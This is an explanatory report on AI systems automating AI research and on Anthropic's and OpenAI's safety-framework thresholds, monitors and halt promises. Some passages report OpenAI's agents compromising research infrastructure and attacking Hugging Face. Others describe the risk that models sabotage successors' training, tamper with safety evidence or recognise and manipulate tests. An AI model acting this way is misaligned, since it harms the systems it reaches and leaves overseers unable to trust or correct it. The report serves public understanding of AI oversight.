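# Safeguards for AI research that automates the development of AI

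## What it means for AI to automate AI research

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done largely by AI systems, with or without human direction. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the idea to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained speculation for decades. In 2026, two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), began to publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. Both companies are continuing this work, though they have warned that it could weaken human control over AI.

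### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pretraining, computers automatically adjust these numbers until the network predicts text and other data well. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. A training run is one long stretch of such adjustment, and a large run uses thousands of specialised chips.

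Much of the human labour goes into working out what a training run should contain. Researchers think of a possible improvement, write code to try it, and run experiments, usually at small scale first. They also write evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. During the run they watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and they add the ideas that worked to the main model. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes roughly this sequence and notes that a failure at any step can hold up all the others. A finished model also needs software for inference, the stage at which it answers users.

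AI now handles some of these steps well and others poorly. The best public breakdown covers agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task by itself, running code and checking the results. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up published on 18 November, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of assignments to write inference code. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more figures from the same study, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

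Success also varies with the length of the task. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may not be due to better models.

Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job, and this part of AI research has been the slowest to be automated. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the nonprofit Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models came from. Infobae's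 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These accounts rely on memory, and credit for an idea is hard to divide.

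### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, AI assists researchers. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their own files. A person chose every step, and the model sped up some of them.

At the next degree of automation, a person sets the research question and the standard of success, and the AI works out the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an example from April 2026 that investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic fixed a floor (how well the weak supervisor does alone) and a ceiling (how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers), and measured how much of the gap between them a method could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses,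 tested them and shared findings, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Full recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which a model designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. No real example exists yet. Anthropic describes it as a "virtual lab" that AI systems run while people check the output, with the pace of progress set by the supply of computing power. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that full automation at xAI might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. By his own account, xAI's process was not yet fully automatic.

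Fully automated research differs from directed research in requiring the AI to judge which question to ask, which result to trust, and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this judgment. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good move, the models won only about 20%. The test therefore supports the claim that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose as well as researchers.

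The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because people use it for different degrees of automation. In June, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's November report uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for the extreme case. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*, an Associated Press article by Huamani and Ortutay in the Los Angeles Times, found the same split across the industry. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, with researchers using one generation of models to write code for the next.

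Critics of the companies exploit the same ambiguity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued that a rising share of AI-written code is a sign of a helpful tool, not a great leap. He and Anthropic can both be right, because a company can be well into directed research and still be far from the full version. It is clearest to treat the matter as one of degree and define recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which in turn help to build theirs. This definition leaves open whether each round speeds up the next.

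### What the developers report about themselves

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

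Speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If 80% of a job became instantaneous and the other 20% took as long as before, the whole job would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review as the new bottleneck.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what work it needs, develop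 and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The index is based on internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic calls it a prototype. The company plans regular updates but appears not to have published one by the end of November 2026.

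OpenAI has set two goals for automating AI research. On 6 September it announced that it had reached the first, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

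OpenAI's other figures put the announcement of the intern in context. In October, its agents working alone still failed on about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of that length involved at least one human intervention. The definition therefore depends heavily on the words "under human direction". The September report also sets no success rate that a system must reach to qualify.

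Other figures show that OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents. At list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both figures are evidence that the tools are valuable to researchers, but they are weaker evidence about how fast models improve, since OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period.

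All of these numbers come from the companies, which chose the measures, hold the records and in several cases used their own models as judges. One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was running at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

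### Why safeguards at release come too late

Many familiar safeguards take effect when a model reaches the public. A developer tests the model before launch, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitors customers' accounts for misuse. But automated research takes place through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before or without any public release. A model can therefore help build its successor before any customer has used it.

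In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Developers' internal models may also be stronger than their public ones. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford to that effect in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that policymakers struggle to tell how fast the research moves because most of it happens within the frontier developers.

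Events at OpenAI show that AI systems can be dangerous before they are released. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it restricted internal work with Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Astra was not released until September. A rule that applied only at launch would not have affected either decision.

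One of the two outcomes that worry developers most is that progress outruns safety work, especially alignment, which aims to make a system's goals match what people intend. OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace. At Anthropic, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for the research and development that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, and because safety research often needs more thought than computing.

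The other fear is that people will stop understanding how models are made. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, a flaw in one model can pass into the next without anyone seeing where it entered. In June, Anthropic described a bad outcome in which today's rare cases of misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood each time, until people lose control. Some of its staff have already experienced a milder loss of understanding. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

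Developers and the governments that oversee them can strengthen safeguards, slow the research or forgo it. One existing safeguard is Anthropic's monitor, which screens every action by the agents on its main platform and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, so AI does most of the monitoring as well as most of the work.

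Slowing AI development is difficult. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Forgoing research on automating AI development appeals to people who think no safeguard will hold. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the pursuit of self-improving AI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". OpenAI replies that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, so a developer that doesn't build one also forgoes automated safety research.

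## What the developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set out what they will do when AI takes over much of their research. These commitments appear in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify dangerous levels of capability, called thresholds, and the measures the company will take when a model reaches them. Anthropic first issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025.

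Both companies intend to keep automating research past their thresholds with stronger safeguards, and neither framework includes a promise to stop permanently. If the safeguards are not ready, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them. Anthropic had a similar promise until February 2026, but now promises a delay only in circumstances that depend on its competitors. Neither company has a commitment to stop that is both unilateral (made regardless of what competitors do) and without exceptions.

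| Threshold | What reaches it | Promised response | Does the promise hold whatever competitors do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research and development (version 3.3, 26 May 2026) | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the rise | Pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess Claude's alignment, test safeguards, publish the findings with outside review | Yes for these measures, though many are goals that Anthropic may revise. A promised delay depends on competitors |
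| OpenAI, High self-improvement (version 2, 15 April 2025) | A model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Yes, but OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement (version 2, 15 April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Yes, with the same exception |

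Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft also publish safety frameworks. Each company chooses its own thresholds and responses, so the promises of Anthropic and OpenAI are not industry-wide commitments.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Early versions of Anthropic's policy were based on a pledge of restraint. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The pledge covered training as well as release, so it applied even to models that only Anthropic's own staff would use, and it did not depend on what other developers did.

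In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for systems that can significantly advance AI development, because it feared that progress might become too fast for it to evaluate new risks. It also thought such systems would give early warning of automation in other fields of research. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level by dramatically speeding up "effective scaling". This term roughly means the combined growth of computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it.

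Once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to make a case that it had identified the most pressing risks from a model with bad goals, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its online log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

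Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. It cited a collective action problem, in which no single developer can control the danger from AI because it depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on without any, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

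The argument works only if the developers who would overtake Anthropic are less careful than it is, and if a pause by Anthropic would not persuade them to pause too. Every developer that believes itself more careful than the rest can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. To address this, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company, must also approve.

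Anthropic could have made a smaller change. OpenAI had already addressed the same worry in April 2025 by promising to halt, with an exception if a rival goes ahead without safeguards.

Version 3.0 also changed what counts as adequate protection. Earlier versions defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models, and now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. This is more flexible, which helps because nobody knows yet which controls will work on those models. It is also harder to check, because an outsider can see whether a company has installed a listed control, but experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in the policy.

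### What counts as reaching Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's new policy has one threshold for automated research. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples. For now it tests models only on AI research, which suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers in the policy very quickly.

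In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which models improve, or only doubling how much each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which models improve.

The difference is large, because researchers' work is only one source of progress. Suppose that half of the improvement came from researchers' ideas and half from growth in computing power. If AI doubled what the researchers produced and computing power grew as before, models would improve one and a half times as fast, which is still well short of the threshold.

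*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the definition of the threshold as it stood on 12 November. A single model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company can also reach it if its models together improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

To judge whether the pace has doubled, Anthropic compares the current rate of progress both with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Because the expected rate is a guess, also using the observed record makes it harder to mistake a return to an earlier fast spell for an effect of automation. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the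 trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued, so a single jump that then levelled off would not count.

The definition requires AI to account for only "a substantial part" of the speedup. A year in which the pace of progress doubled, partly because Anthropic bought more chips and partly because Claude did more of the research, could meet it.

Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling for the threshold to apply, so it does not have to wait for the doubling to show up in finished models. Anthropic relied on this wording when it declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026.

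### What Anthropic will do at the threshold

The policy has a table with two columns of safeguards. One column holds Anthropic's plans as a company, which it expects to carry out whatever others do. The other holds recommendations for the whole industry, and of these Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the threshold for automated research, the company's own plans are to:

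- run "moonshot" research projects, meaning ambitious and perhaps unconventional ones, on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers in the world
- reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and for training that departs from the published document defining Claude's character
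- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, in part by studying the inner workings of the network and by testing whether its own auditing methods can miss a problem
- become better at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, which at least one independent expert will review

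Most of these plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals that Anthropic maintains. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts the plans among the unilateral commitments, but at this threshold Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets on which it will grade its own progress, and as "not hard commitments". It may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

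By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had launched the roadmap's moonshot projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself. It is much harder to establish that a project has made a model's parameters safe from a hostile government than to check that the project has been launched.

The industry column is much more demanding. Under it, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security near SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer should make the same argument about its own insiders, with controls that limit even the chief executive. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause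 a catastrophe on their own. AI may by then have produced much of the evidence for these arguments, so the developer should consider whether its models have tampered with it.

The two columns differ in kind as well as in strictness. Anthropic's plans are mostly activities, while its recommendations are conclusions that a developer has to be able to defend. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise by completing every activity on its list and still be unable to argue that it is safe to continue. The company acknowledges this gap. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but wrote that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

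Another threshold in the policy, which may matter just as much to automated research, concerns "high-stakes sabotage", in which an AI system with wide access and some capacity for deception makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. For this threshold, the company does expect to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone, which is to have a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. It does not guarantee this, because future models may learn to recognise tests and manipulate them.

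Anthropic's promises about publication are firmer. It says it will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. An internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. Within 30 days of finding that it is using such a model, the company must publish a discussion of how the model changes the last report. Covering internal models matters because most of the acceleration happens out of public view.

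Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model that the policy defines as "highly capable" and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The definition of "highly capable" uses the same test as the research threshold. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since version 3.2 of the policy (29 April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

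### When Anthropic would still delay

Promises to delay survive in an appendix on competitors. They apply to two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
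- **Its competitors are safe.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

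Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy because this case looked likely, yet it promises no delay if it happens. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because both promises take effect only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong. Anthropic warned that in many cases it will not know enough to determine whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

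In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company has since used that freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But this freedom does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and any company has it.

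The prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares bears on the extreme case of full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic states there that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive models safely without meaningful human supervision. It also warns investors, in a passage Zinner quotes, that it may "lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. The statement about supervision is an expectation that Anthropic could revise as the technology changes. It is also the closest the company comes to ruling out a particular degree of automation, since the threshold in its policy triggers safeguards rather than a limit on what Claude may do.

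### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was part of a broader category for autonomous models until April 2025, when OpenAI separated it because it saw a distinct danger in a sudden acceleration that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

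A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In an internal poll, OpenAI asked its researchers almost the same question, and nearly all of them preferred the newest model. A poll is weaker evidence than a formal finding, but the answers suggest that OpenAI's researchers already have the kind of help the High level describes.

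OpenAI requires only modest safeguards at the High level. It must have security controls that meet its High standard, chiefly to stop others from stealing the model. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. It has no such requirement for models that reach High in self-improvement, even though internal research is where that capability would be used. OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further step for models that can also carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It treats High mainly as a warning, and says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require.

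A model reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI gives two indicators. The early one is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late one is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, and the company would have to sustain that pace for several months.

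Under its late indicator, OpenAI tolerates far more acceleration than Anthropic does. Progress at three times the normal pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but not OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up, although the two companies use different baselines. The gap is wider still because OpenAI waits for several months of evidence. At four weeks per generation, it could produce three new generations in a quarter before confirming that it should have stopped. This makes the early indicator important, but OpenAI does not specify which tests would show that an agent is a superhuman research scientist.

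The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the level is too permissive, that nobody can measure it, and that it contains a loophole. The complaint about measurement is fair, because OpenAI gives the gap between o1 and o3 as an example but no rule for deciding when two later models differ by as much, and it leaves "several months" undefined. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Outsiders could check this number, but it would measure how difficult a task a model can do, not how fast models improve.

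Two provisions could let OpenAI get around the halt. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself writes that standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying them should not be enough. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, only advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

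The other provision lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

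Both companies have allowed for a careless rival, but OpenAI needs firm evidence about a competitor before it may relax its safeguards, while Anthropic needs firm evidence about its competitors before it must delay. When nobody knows what the other companies are doing, as is normal, OpenAI must therefore stop under its policy and Anthropic may continue under its own.

### How the promise of a halt worked for Astra

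OpenAI has not announced a model at the Critical level for self-improvement, but it has announced one at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt. On 7 August 2026, it restricted Astra because of evidence concerning the cybersecurity level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, tied the company's new safeguards to this evidence and to a separate incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards for its release, which began that month.

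The formal designation came 25 days after the first restriction. A supporter of the framework could say that it worked, since OpenAI slowed down, strengthened its protections despite the added overhead, and only then released the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A sceptic could point out that a halt may be short if it ends when the company is satisfied with its own safeguards, and that OpenAI moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

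The precedent applies only partly to self-improvement. A company can make a model with dangerous hacking skills safer for the public by training it to refuse certain requests and by choosing who can use its full abilities. These measures do little when the danger comes from the company itself using the model to build the next one.

The episode also led OpenAI to start revising its framework. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Constantin reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at that level. The self-improvement levels given here date from April 2025, and the rewrite could change them.

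On 18 November OpenAI described the protections it now uses during research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures already apply, whereas the framework's promises take effect only when a model crosses a threshold.

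### What OpenAI has said since September

While the framework was under revision, OpenAI's leaders made several broader statements about self-improvement. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI development should move as fast as confidence in safety allows. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he favoured combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns when necessary. He also thought that voluntary frameworks, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might eventually have to become widely mandated standards.

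Later that month OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company added that whether to proceed should depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. This is more restrictive than anything in the framework, which doesn't require a public vote or government decision before OpenAI reaches the Critical level. But OpenAI gave no test for "safely", and it has kept its goal of an automated AI researcher.

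The statement came with a proposal for international technical standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these would include common measures of progress towards self-improvement, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI said it did not intend licensing, compulsory testing before release, or official approval of models. In June, according to Daily Sabah, it had raised the stronger idea of an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary".

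On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first such test to focus on monitorability, or how well people can still follow what a model is doing.

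To decide when a model has reached a threshold, they suggest using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words that come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that a model could not go below without further proof of safety.

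The measure has known defects. Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also describes a single model and does not directly measure how much of a company's research AI does or how fast that research is moving. A company could hand over most of its research to AI without reaching the limit, so perplexity could not replace the Critical level for self-improvement.

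In the essay's most quoted sentence, Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They call this a commitment that every frontier developer should be willing to make. It is unilateral in form, because it does not mention competitors. But it does not specify any event that would oblige OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI would presumably decide whether a given way of building superintelligence gave up control.

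The rest of the essay relies on cooperation. Altman and Brockman recall that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether others were following comparable standards. They argue that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. Diario TI notes that they do not say what the first limit would be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also assign no specific role to governments. On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law letting public agencies or licensed third parties block a model's training or release. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),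 Altman described OpenAI's proposal as "a high-level idea" and said that "the details will matter a lot".

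## The case for continuing with stronger safeguards

Several of the people leading this research accept that it is dangerous and have publicly argued for continuing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why a company worried about AI should build it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains why OpenAI now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement. Jeff Clune, who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, gives his personal reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues against pausing unilaterally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, not the company's.

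Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. Several developers can build AI systems that do AI research, and they will probably carry on if one of them stops.
2. One company's stopping would therefore change who leads and little else.
3. The size of the risk depends on how developers do the work.
4. AI that can do research can also speed up the work of making AI safe.
5. A careful developer at or near the front draws others towards its practices.

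Amodei and Pachocki conclude that a responsible developer should continue the research and strengthen its safeguards as the systems improve. But Amodei also wants the whole field to slow down, and Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

### Would others build it anyway?

At least three American companies report that AI is speeding up their research. Fortune reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to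 twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a company that stopped for a year could expect rivals in both countries to pass it.

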